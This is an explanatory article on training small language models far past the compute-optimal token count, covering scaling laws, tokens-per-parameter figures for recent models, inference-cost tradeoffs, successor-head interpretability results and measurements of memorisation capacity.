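# Small language models trained far past the compute-optimal token count: do they learn shared mechanisms or pack heuristics more densely?

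## What does it mean to train a model past the compute-optimal point?

Overtraining a language model means training it on more text than is compute-optimal. The compute-optimal point is the split between model size and amount of text that gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed computing budget. Developers of small models now deliberately go past it, some by a factor of a hundred or more, because the extra text improves a model that stays cheap to run. The network then has to fit far more text per parameter, and how this affects its inner workings is an open question. It may come to rely on a few general procedures that many tasks share. It may also keep many narrow rules and pack them more densely.

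A language model is a mathematical function with N adjustable numbers, called parameters. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and is trained on D of them. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Cross-entropy loss, which measures prediction error, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of zero would mean that p was always 1. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of about 0.14, or one in seven.

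Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Running one token through a model with N parameters takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to change each parameter takes about twice as many, another 4N. Over D training tokens, this gives C ≈ 6ND. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared this approximation with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10 per cent. If C is fixed, a developer who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of tokens.

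### The loss law and its minimum

Until 2022 developers mostly spent bigger budgets on bigger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, yet both saw about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

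L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, because text is not fully predictable. Its fitted value is 1.69. A/N^α is the penalty for limited size, because even with perfect training, a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training, because the model sees only D tokens and takes a finite number of steps. The fitted constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about a fifth, and doubling the tokens cuts the training penalty by slightly less.

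To find the best split, put D = C/(6N) into the formula. That leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

Raising N shrinks the middle term and swells the last one. At the lowest point the derivative with respect to N is zero, and multiplying that condition through by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. Where the two sides differ, the developer gains by moving compute towards whichever is larger. Solving for each quantity gives

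best N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

best D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues report the two exponents as 0.46 and 0.54, so parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate as budgets rise. Kaplan and colleagues had put them at 0.73 and 0.27 in 2020, which favoured much larger models. The DeepMind group attributes part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule (the plan by which the size of each adjustment shrinks during training): the earlier work used one schedule length for all runs, and this understated what a short run can achieve.

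DeepMind then tested the prediction with Gopher's compute budget of about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. It trained a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. This took about the same compute as Gopher (6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs). Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. The fitted constants give the following losses for the two models, and for a hypothetical model of one billion parameters at two lengths of training.

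| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Small model, shorter training | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| Small model, longer training | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.19 |

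Training the small model on a hundred times more tokens removes most of its data penalty but doesn't change its size penalty. As a result, the size penalty is the smaller of the two at 20 tokens per parameter but the larger at 2,000. The figure for 2 trillion tokens is extrapolated well beyond the runs used to fit the law, so its second decimal is not very reliable, but the change in which penalty is larger follows from the form of the law.

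### How firm is the figure of twenty?

The well-known ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used alongside their fitted formula. In one, they read the optimum from training curves by taking the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. In the other, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. For a model of one billion parameters, these methods give 20.2 and 20.0 billion tokens. The fitted formula gives about 27 tokens per parameter at one billion parameters, 41 at ten billion and 61 at 67 billion. On that estimate, Chinchilla was too large for its budget, and the best model would have had 40 billion parameters. DeepMind chose 70 billion, from the top of the range that its methods gave.

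The compute-optimal ratio also varies with the data and training recipe. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) tested it on the Pile, a public text collection, and also found roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (July 2025), which fitted scaling laws to more than 500 models, found 10 to 12. The study compared ways of selecting web documents, but the ratio stayed about the same across selection methods and for unfiltered text, so the results do not support crediting the lower ratio to better selection. Its text collections and model design both differed from DeepMind's, and either might explain the gap.

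The ratios here are tokens divided by all parameters, including the embeddings, the table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Including the embeddings hardly changes the ratio for a large model, but it matters for a small one. In the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, with 111 million parameters, the table for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens takes up about 39 million of them. Its 2.2 billion training tokens come to 20 per parameter with the table and about 30 without it.

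None of this makes much difference near the optimum, because loss changes little there. Dey and colleagues found that Pythia 12B, a model from the research group EleutherAI trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, had a loss only 0.3 per cent above their compute-optimal curve. That gap is too small to justify calling the model overtrained. A model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter is overtrained by all of these estimates.

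### Overtraining is not overfitting

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training text, so that it keeps improving on that text while getting worse on unseen text. This normally requires training on the same text more than once. In single-epoch pretraining, nearly every document appears only once, so each batch is new when the model predicts it, and the training loss also measures performance on unseen text. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. Some text does repeat, though, and Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 1.24 over the main web collection.

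Dey and colleagues report that their Cerebras-GPT 2.7B, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, reached a test loss of 1.834 on the Pile. Pythia 2.8B is almost the same size but was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 107 per parameter, and reached 1.720. The extra text improved its predictions on unseen documents, but a larger model trained on fewer tokens per parameter did slightly better with about the same compute: Cerebras-GPT 6.7B, also at 20 tokens per parameter, reached 1.704. Different teams trained the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models with different recipes, so the gap between 1.704 and 1.720 is only a rough estimate of how much worse it is to overtrain a smaller model, though it is much smaller than the improvement from 1.834 to 1.720.

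A gap between training loss and test loss is the standard symptom of memorising, and single-epoch training largely removes that gap. But "Wednesday comes after Tuesday" is true in millions of documents, so a model that has stored this as an isolated fact will do as well on a new document as one that has derived it from a general rule about sequences. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two models by their loss on unseen text and have to look at their components.

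### One successor operation or three tables

Suppose a model has to continue three sequences that end in Tuesday, March and seven. It should predict Wednesday, April and eight. The components that together carry out such a task form a circuit, and at least three circuit designs would give the same answers.

The model could use a single successor operation for days, months and numbers. It would represent each word as a position in a list plus the identity of the list, advance the position by one, and convert the result back into a word. This would be a shared mechanism, a circuit or part of a circuit that does the same work for many tasks or inputs. Alternatively, the model could store a separate table for each of the three lists. Each entry would be a heuristic, a narrow rule that gives the right answer, or makes it more likely, only for a limited set of inputs. The remaining possibility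 is that the model has three tables but stores them in overlapping directions.

Inside the network, the state at each token is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for something, such as "this word is Tuesday". In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. A third feature can still fit if the three directions are 120 degrees apart, but each active feature then produces a false reading of minus one half for each of the other two. A network can discard negative readings, so this does no harm when only one feature is active. When two are active together, each reads at half its proper strength. Representing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. Because the features interfere with each other when they are active together,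 it suits features that rarely occur together.

A shared successor operation saves less storage than it appears to, because the model still has to store each item's position, such as March being the third month and Tuesday the second day. Those positions take about as much storage as tables listing which item follows which. The saving comes from sharing the step from one item to the next, and it is larger if the model also uses the positions for other tasks, such as comparing dates or counting forward by several months.

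Real models contain parts that resemble the successor operation. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, on eight lists, including days, months, number words and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if it favoured the right next item for more than half of the entries, and found such heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia 1.4B, they could also split a word's representation into one part for its place in a list and another for which list it belongs to. Combining the place from the Roman numeral II with the list from Monday gave Tuesday, even though they hadn't used Roman numerals to fit the split.

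The sharing was incomplete, however. Gould and colleagues isolated ten features that track the last digit of an item's position in its sequence. Subtracting the "five" feature from *fifth* and adding the "seven" feature made the head favour *eighth*, as a shared code for position would predict. Edits that moved an item to a higher digit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. For days of the week, the features did not steer the head. So in one well-studied model, *seven* and *March* appear to share a mechanism that *Tuesday* uses differently or not at all.

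The same head also helps to complete acronyms. In a sample of ordinary text, succession accounted for only 38 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. Finding one component at work in two tasks is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since the component may do unrelated work in each. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, distinguish components that serve several tasks because the tasks need the same function from those that do so because a network has far more features than neurons. To show that the function was the same, they traced what each part does. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, one head identifies items that stand in sequence, another passes this information to the final position, and a third attends to the latest item and promotes its successor. Removing any one of these heads from the circuit cut performance on numerals,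 number words and months by between 28 and 73 per cent.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a multi-step mechanism that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses to work out which month falls six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 (for August) to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers transplanted internal states between a plain sum and a calendar question, the results were predictable.

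Shared parts do exist in models with long training, such as Pythia 1.4B, which was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, but this does not show whether long training produced them. Suppose a developer holds a model at one billion parameters and raises its training text from 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss falls. The model may have merged its tables into one operation and used the freed capacity for something else. It may have kept every table and packed them together more densely, with more overlap. Or it may have left rarer lists, such as the months of the Islamic calendar, unlearned. Which of these happens, and for which kinds of knowledge?

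## How far past that point do small open models go, and what do the extra tokens buy?

Developers now train the smallest models on well over 2,000 tokens per parameter. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected figures for 257 base models, which have had no training after pretraining, and checked each against its developer's report. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, those with fewer than a billion parameters saw a median of about 6,800 tokens per parameter, or 340 times the Chinchilla ratio. The median was 1,040 for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, had a median of 1,640 tokens per parameter in use.

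The medians cover only developers who publish both parameter and token counts, and they include repeated text each time the model trains on it. Even if a model saw the same text four times, 1,040 tokens per parameter would still mean 260 tokens of unique text per parameter. Published parameter counts usually include the embeddings, and excluding them would raise the ratios.

The ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025, according to *Open-weight models*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI. Recent models in that sample had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. This is lower than the census figures for small models, probably because Epoch AI lists mainly models above 10 billion parameters. The ratio rose faster in Meta's small Llama models. The first 7B model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, its successor on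 2 trillion and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*), a thirteenfold rise in tokens per parameter in about 14 months.

The table below lists eight dense models. The figures for the four smallest come from Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M*, the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), and Hugging Face's model descriptions, *SmolLM2* and *SmolLM3* (2025). The Gemma 2 figures are Google's, as cited in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026), and the Nemotron and Llama 2 figures come from Epoch AI.

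| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-350M | 2026 | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2024 | 135 million | 2 trillion | 14,800 |
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 2026 | 300 million | 4.1 trillion | 13,700 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 |
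| Nemotron-3-8B | 2023 | 8 billion | 3.8 trillion | 475 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |

Liquid AI trained the previous version of its 350M model on 10 trillion tokens, or 28,600 per parameter, and the newer version on 28 trillion. By the 6ND approximation, the longer run took about 5.9 × 10²² FLOPs. The same compute would train a 22-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, and every scaling law discussed here predicts a much lower loss for that model.

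### Paying for use as well as training

The compute-optimal model is the cheapest one to train for a given loss, but its developer also pays whenever someone uses it. Every token that the user or the model writes costs about 2N operations more. Sardana and colleagues therefore fix the loss they want and look for the model with the lowest total cost over its lifetime:

6ND + 2NT

T is the number of tokens the model will process in use. With DeepMind's loss law, the minimum satisfies

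αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) · (1 + T/(3D))

If nobody uses the model, T is zero and the condition is the same as Chinchilla's. If the model processes three times as many tokens in use as in training, the two phases take equal compute and the last bracket is 2. One per cent more parameters must then lower the loss by twice as much as one per cent more training tokens, because extra parameters add compute in both phases. Meeting that condition requires a smaller model trained for longer. The equations have no general closed-form solution for N and D, so the team solved them numerically.

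A model with 30 billion parameters is compute-optimal at 1.56 trillion training tokens, according to DeepMind's fitted formula. If the model will process 5 trillion tokens in use, a 16.4-billion-parameter model trained on 3.27 trillion tokens could replace it, reaching the same predicted loss with 16 per cent less compute for training and use combined. The smaller model's training still amounts to only 200 tokens per parameter.

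Minimizing the dollar cost raises the ratio of training tokens to parameters further, because chips are used less efficiently when generating text than in training. During training, they can run at around half their peak arithmetic rate. When a model generates text one token at a time, they spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, and Sardana and colleagues assume they run at 1 per cent of the peak rate. On that assumption, the cheapest model that reaches the same loss and serves the same 5 trillion inference tokens has 8.6 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens, about 1,400 per parameter. The total cost falls from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. A developer who can process many users' requests together would use the chips more efficiently, and so would save less by choosing the smaller model. The developer also has to guess the demand before training starts.

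This configuration has the highest ratio of those for which they publish cost estimates, but its ratio is still far below those of the smallest models in the table. A likely reason is that the developers of those models don't choose the size freely. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* settles on 300 million parameters after measuring speed and memory on actual devices. With each weight stored in 4 bits, the model takes up 173 MB and generates up to 466 tokens a second on an iPad Pro. Liquid AI likewise offers its 350M model for devices with tight memory limits and gives its footprint as under 1 GB. Once the device fixes the parameter count N, the developer can no longer optimise the split of compute between parameters and tokens. More tokens keep lowering the predicted loss, so the developer stops when training on another trillion is no longer worth the cost.

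### Many attempts from a small model

Another argument for small models is that, when users can check answers, they can ask a small model many times instead of asking a large one once. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1 and k = 27, that is 94 per cent.

Roberts and colleagues fix a computing budget for each use of the model, which allows k = budget/(2N) attempts, so halving the model's size doubles the attempts. They add a term G/k^γ to DeepMind's loss law for the penalty of having few attempts. For a fixed training budget, the best size then satisfies

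αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

The last term is new. Extra parameters now leave fewer attempts as well as fewer training tokens, so the optimum shifts to a smaller model with a larger size penalty. A second method, which predicts accuracy directly and accounts for differences in question difficulty, gives an even smaller optimal model.

To test this, the researchers took 85 existing models and trained 21 more at higher ratios of tokens to parameters, all with fewer than a billion parameters. At a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, they gave each model as much compute per use as one pass through a billion-parameter model, enough for a 37-million-parameter model to make 27 attempts. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, a model of that size trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter succeeded 49.9 per cent of the time. The compute-optimal model, with 455 million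 parameters and about 21 tokens per parameter, succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time.

Overtrained models also won on the other seven tasks, but some of those wins are weak evidence. On three established question sets, the winning scores were 1.4 per cent or less. Five of the eight comparisons were with a 901-million-parameter model trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, well short of the usual 20. The score also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so users benefit only if they can identify the right attempt, for example by running tests on a computer program. After fine-tuning, the results still favoured long training, but somewhat less strongly. The study makes a reasonable case for small, long-trained models where answers are easy to check, though its forecasts for much larger budgets are extrapolations.

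### What longer training buys

The runs by Huang and colleagues show that more training can make up for a smaller size. A model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, trained on 400 tokens per parameter, reached a loss of 2.3890. One with 206 million such parameters, trained on 25 tokens per parameter, reached 2.3893. On a set of 109 tasks, the small model needed 0.863 bits per byte of text to encode the correct answer, and the large one needed 0.868. The small model took 2.7 times as much compute to train but uses less than half as much per token when run, so its total compute becomes lower after about 46 billion tokens of use.

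The price of the exchange rises as training goes on. The team fitted a law to its runs, which for an ordinary transformer is

L = 0.5 + [(1.75/n^0.112)^3.75 + (1.40/d^0.126)^3.75]^(1/3.75)

where n is the number of non-embedding parameters in units of 100 million, and d is the number of fresh training tokens in units of 10 billion. DeepMind's law adds the size penalty to the data penalty. Here they combine more like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, except that the exponent is 3.75 where Pythagoras has 2. As a result, the larger term largely sets the loss, and shrinking the smaller one soon stops helping.

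For a model with 100 million parameters, n = 1 and the size term is 1.75 however many tokens it trains on. At 20 tokens per parameter, d = 0.2 and the data term is 1.71. The two terms combine to 2.08, and adding 0.5 gives a loss of 2.58. At 6,800 tokens per parameter the data term falls to 0.82, but the combined figure only falls to 1.78, for a loss of 2.28, because the size term is still 1.75. With unlimited data the loss would approach 0.5 + 1.75 = 2.25.

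| Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 billion | 2.58 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10 billion | 2.43 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 40 billion | 2.35 | 0.10 |
| 1,600 | 160 billion | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| 6,800 | 680 billion | 2.28 | 0.03 |
| Unlimited | – | 2.25 | 0 |

On these figures, training to 1,600 tokens per parameter closes 84 per cent of the gap between the loss at 20 and the floor. Training to 6,800 closes 92 per cent but takes more than four times as much text. The 206-million-parameter model reached the last loss in the table before the floor, 2.277 to three decimals, in an actual run at 100 tokens per parameter. The smaller model would need about 16 times the training compute to match it, and would have to process some 1.8 trillion tokens in use before its lower compute per token made up for the extra training.

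The row for 6,800 tokens per parameter lies outside the range of the data. The training runs reached 1,600 tokens per parameter only by making four passes over 400 distinct ones, equivalent under the fitted law to about 1,540 fresh ones. The law is accurate within that range. Fitted on models of up to 271 million parameters including embeddings, it predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3 per cent. That test checked the law on a larger model but not on longer training.

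How far a model is from the floor also depends on how the two penalties combine. Under DeepMind's additive law, a model with 100 million parameters trained on 6,800 tokens per parameter still has a fifth of the data penalty it had at 20, or about 0.20 of loss. Under the newer law, only 8 per cent of the original gap remains. The smaller gap is better supported, because when Huang and colleagues tried both forms on their own runs, the additive form's errors were about three times as large. It is unsettled how much of the 2.25 comes from the model's size and how much from the unpredictability of text. The 0.5 is the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed, and without that limit it fell to between 0 and 0.3 with an equally good fit.

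### Do the curves flatten at extreme ratios?

Sardana and colleagues went past 1,600 tokens per parameter without repeating data. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Only the 150M model went past 1,000 tokens per parameter, and it reached 10,000. Loss and average error on benchmark tasks kept falling throughout, though each further drop took far more text than the one before. The longest run used a larger batch size than the other 150M runs, so its exact position on the curve is a little uncertain.

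Loss fell more slowly than fits to short runs would predict. The team first fitted DeepMind's formula to runs of at most 100 tokens per parameter, then added longer runs, and the fitted curve became flatter each time. For a 150M model going from 20 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, the fit to short runs predicts a fall in loss of about 0.8, while the fit to all the runs predicts about 0.6. None of the fits matched the longest 150M runs well. A law in which the larger penalty dominates would produce this kind of slowdown, but nobody has yet shown that it fits these runs.

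The researchers also take the absence of a plateau as a reason to doubt Harm de Vries's earlier proposal that a model below about 30 per cent of the compute-optimal size can never catch up, however long it trains. But loss still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter doesn't settle the matter, because a curve can keep falling forever and still stay above a floor. Under the law of Huang and colleagues, a model of 100 million parameters could never match one of about 440 million trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which puts the critical size at roughly 23 per cent. A better test would be whether the small model ever reaches a lower loss than a larger model it could never match under that law.

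Up to several hundred tokens per parameter, the course of overtraining is easier to predict. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three web datasets, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They assumed that size and data have the same exponent in DeepMind's law, which lets them write the loss in terms of compute C and tokens per parameter M:

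L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) · C^(−η)

The reducible part of the loss, L − E, falls at the same rate with compute at any fixed M, and choosing a higher M multiplies it by a constant. Training at k times the best ratio raises the reducible loss by a factor of (k^η + k^(−η))/2 over the best model for the same compute. With η near 0.15, roughly what DeepMind's exponents imply, the increase is about 14 per cent for k = 32 and 40 per cent for k = 340. The second figure corresponds to the median small model in the census and extrapolates far beyond the tested range.

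Gadre and colleagues used five small runs to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. The prediction was within 0.7 per cent, and the five runs together took about 300 times less compute than the large one. This is compatible with the slowdown that Sardana and colleagues found, because one of the small runs already used 320 tokens per parameter and the target was far below 10,000. Using a somewhat larger set of runs, Gadre and colleagues also predicted the model's average error on 17 tasks to within 3.6 per cent. Individual tasks were much less predictable. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, the forecast for one commonsense test was off by 26 per cent. Loss can therefore improve smoothly while the model's abilities change unevenly, and benchmark scores can even fall at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters.

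The curves give good reason to think that small models approach a limit set by their size. That limit depends on what a model can compute with its parameters as well as on how much information they can hold. Latent feedback, the method Huang and colleagues tested, feeds the network's final state at each token into its input for the next one. It adds only one matrix to the model's parameters, but in the fitted law the model behaves like a transformer with about 1.14 times as many parameters. This lowers the loss floor for a 100-million-parameter model from 2.25 to about 2.22, a gain as large as the one predicted for going from 1,600 to 6,800 tokens per parameter.

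The curves also don't show what happens inside a model as its loss approaches the floor. The loss is an average over all tokens, so the same curve could result from shared mechanisms, more densely packed heuristics or rare lists left unlearned.

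## Does limited capacity push a model from memorising to general rules?

Limited capacity could push a model towards general rules because the model can't store all the information in its training text. Its capacity is the number of bits about that text that its parameters can hold, and a modern training set contains far more. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, and a bit of storage that improves many predictions lowers it more than a bit that improves a few. A model that runs short of space should therefore learn representations that serve many examples at once.

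Addition on a clock with 113 hours shows how much space a rule can save. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and specifying which of the 113 hours is the answer takes 6.8 bits per sum. A table of unrelated entries would need about 87,000 bits. A procedure that adds the two numbers, and subtracts 113 if the total reaches 113, takes the same space whether it covers a hundred sums or all 12,769. Compression pressure comes from the lower loss a model can achieve elsewhere with the space freed by replacing the table with the procedure.

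Measurements confirm a large shortage of capacity. But in experiments on small tasks, networks often found the general rule while they still had room to memorise, which complicates the argument that the shortage pushes models towards general rules. Scarce capacity did more to stop those networks from memorising later than to make them find the rule.

### Separating memorisation from generalisation

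A model that correctly writes out 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the answer or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two possibilities by counting bits. If X is the dataset and M the trained model, the information that the model holds about the data is

total memorisation = H(X) − H(X | M)

H(X) is the number of bits it takes to write the dataset down, and H(X | M) is the number it takes with the model's help. Part of that saving comes from knowing how text works in general. If T stands for the true process that generated the data, the part specific to this dataset is

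unintended memorisation = H(X | T) − H(X | T, M)

The rest of the total is generalisation.

The true process behind English text is unknown, so the team uses a reference model trained on much more data and sometimes larger than the model being tested. A model that gives a passage probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. The unintended memorisation of a passage is the reference model's code length minus the shorter of the two models' code lengths. If the reference model needs 200 bits and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. If the trained model needs 220, the method detects no memorisation.

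To measure capacity without generalisation, the researchers trained transformers of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences contain no pattern, so everything a model stores about them is memorisation. The researchers drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries exactly 11 bits and a 64-token sequence carries 704. The number of bits a model stored rose with the size of the training set and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is enough to store about 36,000 sequences.

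Models of different shapes stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters (bfloat16) and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters. Doubling the precision added only 9 per cent to capacity. These figures are lower bounds, since models might store more with a better training method.

### What happened when the data outgrew the model

The same team then replaced the random tokens with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, again removing every duplicate. Models trained on very small sets memorised every passage and could reproduce the rest of each one from its first 32 tokens. As the information in the set approached a model's capacity, the loss on unseen text rose. Once the data exceeded capacity, at around 100,000 passages depending on the model, that loss fell quickly. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

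Unintended memorisation, measured against a stronger reference model, rose as capacity filled and then declined. On the largest sets, the models completed training passages almost exactly as often as passages they had never seen, so the completions they still got right were of text that anyone with a good knowledge of English could predict. The passages they still memorised were unusual. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on mostly English text, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained stretches of other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew.

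Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that once a model can no longer memorise passages one by one, it is "forced to share information between datapoints to save capacity". This matches the argument from storage, but their experiment can't confirm it. They measured only the probabilities that models give to text and did not examine any circuits. Enlarging the training set also both increases the demand on a model's capacity and provides more evidence about how English works, and the extra evidence would improve predictions on unseen text even in a model with space to spare. In addition, a stored table of the months would count as shared information just as a single successor operation would.

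### The size of the shortage

The capacity figure allows a rough comparison with real training runs. A good model has a loss of about 2 on ordinary text, measured with natural logarithms, which means that about 2.9 bits per token remain unpredicted. If capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can store the unpredictable part of only 3.6/2.9 ≈ 1.2 tokens per parameter. The table applies this estimate to five training ratios from the earlier sections, treating all the text as new.

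| Model | Tokens per parameter | Bits of text per parameter | Multiple of capacity | Storage per token, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 58 | 16 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 5,400 | 1,500 | 0.002 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 14,800 | 43,000 | 12,000 | 0.0002 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 80,000 | 232,000 | 64,000 | 0.00005 |

Gopher was trained on about as much text as it could memorise. A compute-optimal model is already trained on 16 times more text than it could memorise, and training it for longer makes this shortage of capacity worse.

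Other reasonable assumptions change the multiples but not the conclusion. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) fitted a loss floor of 2.365 nats (3.4 bits) per token to small models trained on educational web pages. Using that floor would raise the multiple at 20 tokens per parameter from 16 to 19. The capacity figure is less certain. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cautions that each published value of bits per parameter holds for the dataset size used to measure it. A capacity of 2 bits per parameter instead of 3.6 would raise the same multiple from 16 to 29.

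In the capacity study, Morris and colleagues also examined a test for whether a passage was in the training set, which checks whether the model gives the passage an unusually low loss. They fitted a law for how well this test works and tried the law on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The law predicts that at 100 or more tokens per parameter, the test does no better than chance on an average passage. If so, a model has stopped storing the details of ordinary passages well before it reaches 1,875 tokens per parameter, and any change between those two points must involve something other than storing those details.

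### Why a single pass changes the argument

How strongly these results bear on pretraining depends on how often the text repeats. In the random-token experiments, each model trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, or about two billion sequences in all. If the runs on web text were as long, a model trained on 100,000 passages saw each one about 20,000 times, so memorising a passage would have reduced the loss each time it recurred.

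In single-epoch pretraining, the model trains on each passage only once. That training step makes the passage slightly more probable, but no later step reinforces the change, and many may overwrite it. Even a model with unlimited capacity would gain nothing on future text by keeping the details of a document that never recurs, so limited capacity isn't needed to explain why real language models lose them.

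A model also needs repeated passes over the data to fill its capacity. The model that Morris and colleagues followed had stored about 45 per cent less than its plateau when training ended on the largest random set, which had 8 million sequences. A run of the stated length would have covered that set about 250 times.

What the model can usefully store in a single pass is content that recurs across documents. A simple measure of the value of such content is

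value per bit stored = n·s/b

where b is the storage it takes, n is the number of times it comes up in later text and s is the number of bits it saves each time. Suppose a fact takes 40 bits to store and saves 4 bits on each of 1,000 occasions. Its value is 100 bits saved for each bit stored. A rule that takes 10,000 bits and saves 2 bits on 10 million occasions is worth 2,000. A unique passage is worth nothing at any size. Scarce capacity matters in this competition, but the contestants are facts, common phrases, heuristics and general rules.

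Real training text contains some exact repetition, so document memorising is still relevant. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that repetition reliably lets a model reproduce more of its training text, and that larger models need fewer repetitions. Chudnovsky and colleagues measured the harm from repetition in transformers of 34 to 344 million parameters trained on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. Nine-tenths of each model's training tokens were fresh, and the rest came from a small pool of repeated documents. The researchers shrank this pool from one run to the next, so that each document was repeated more often.

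Loss on unseen text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was typically about 3 per cent higher than in a run without repetition. The 344-million-parameter model did worst when it saw a pool of 4.5 million tokens about 155 times. At 20 tokens per parameter, this repetition reduced its performance to that of a run with two-thirds of the compute. The smallest model did worst when it saw a pool of 50,000 tokens about 1,400 times. Within the range tested, the most damaging number of repeats depended on model size and hardly at all on training length.

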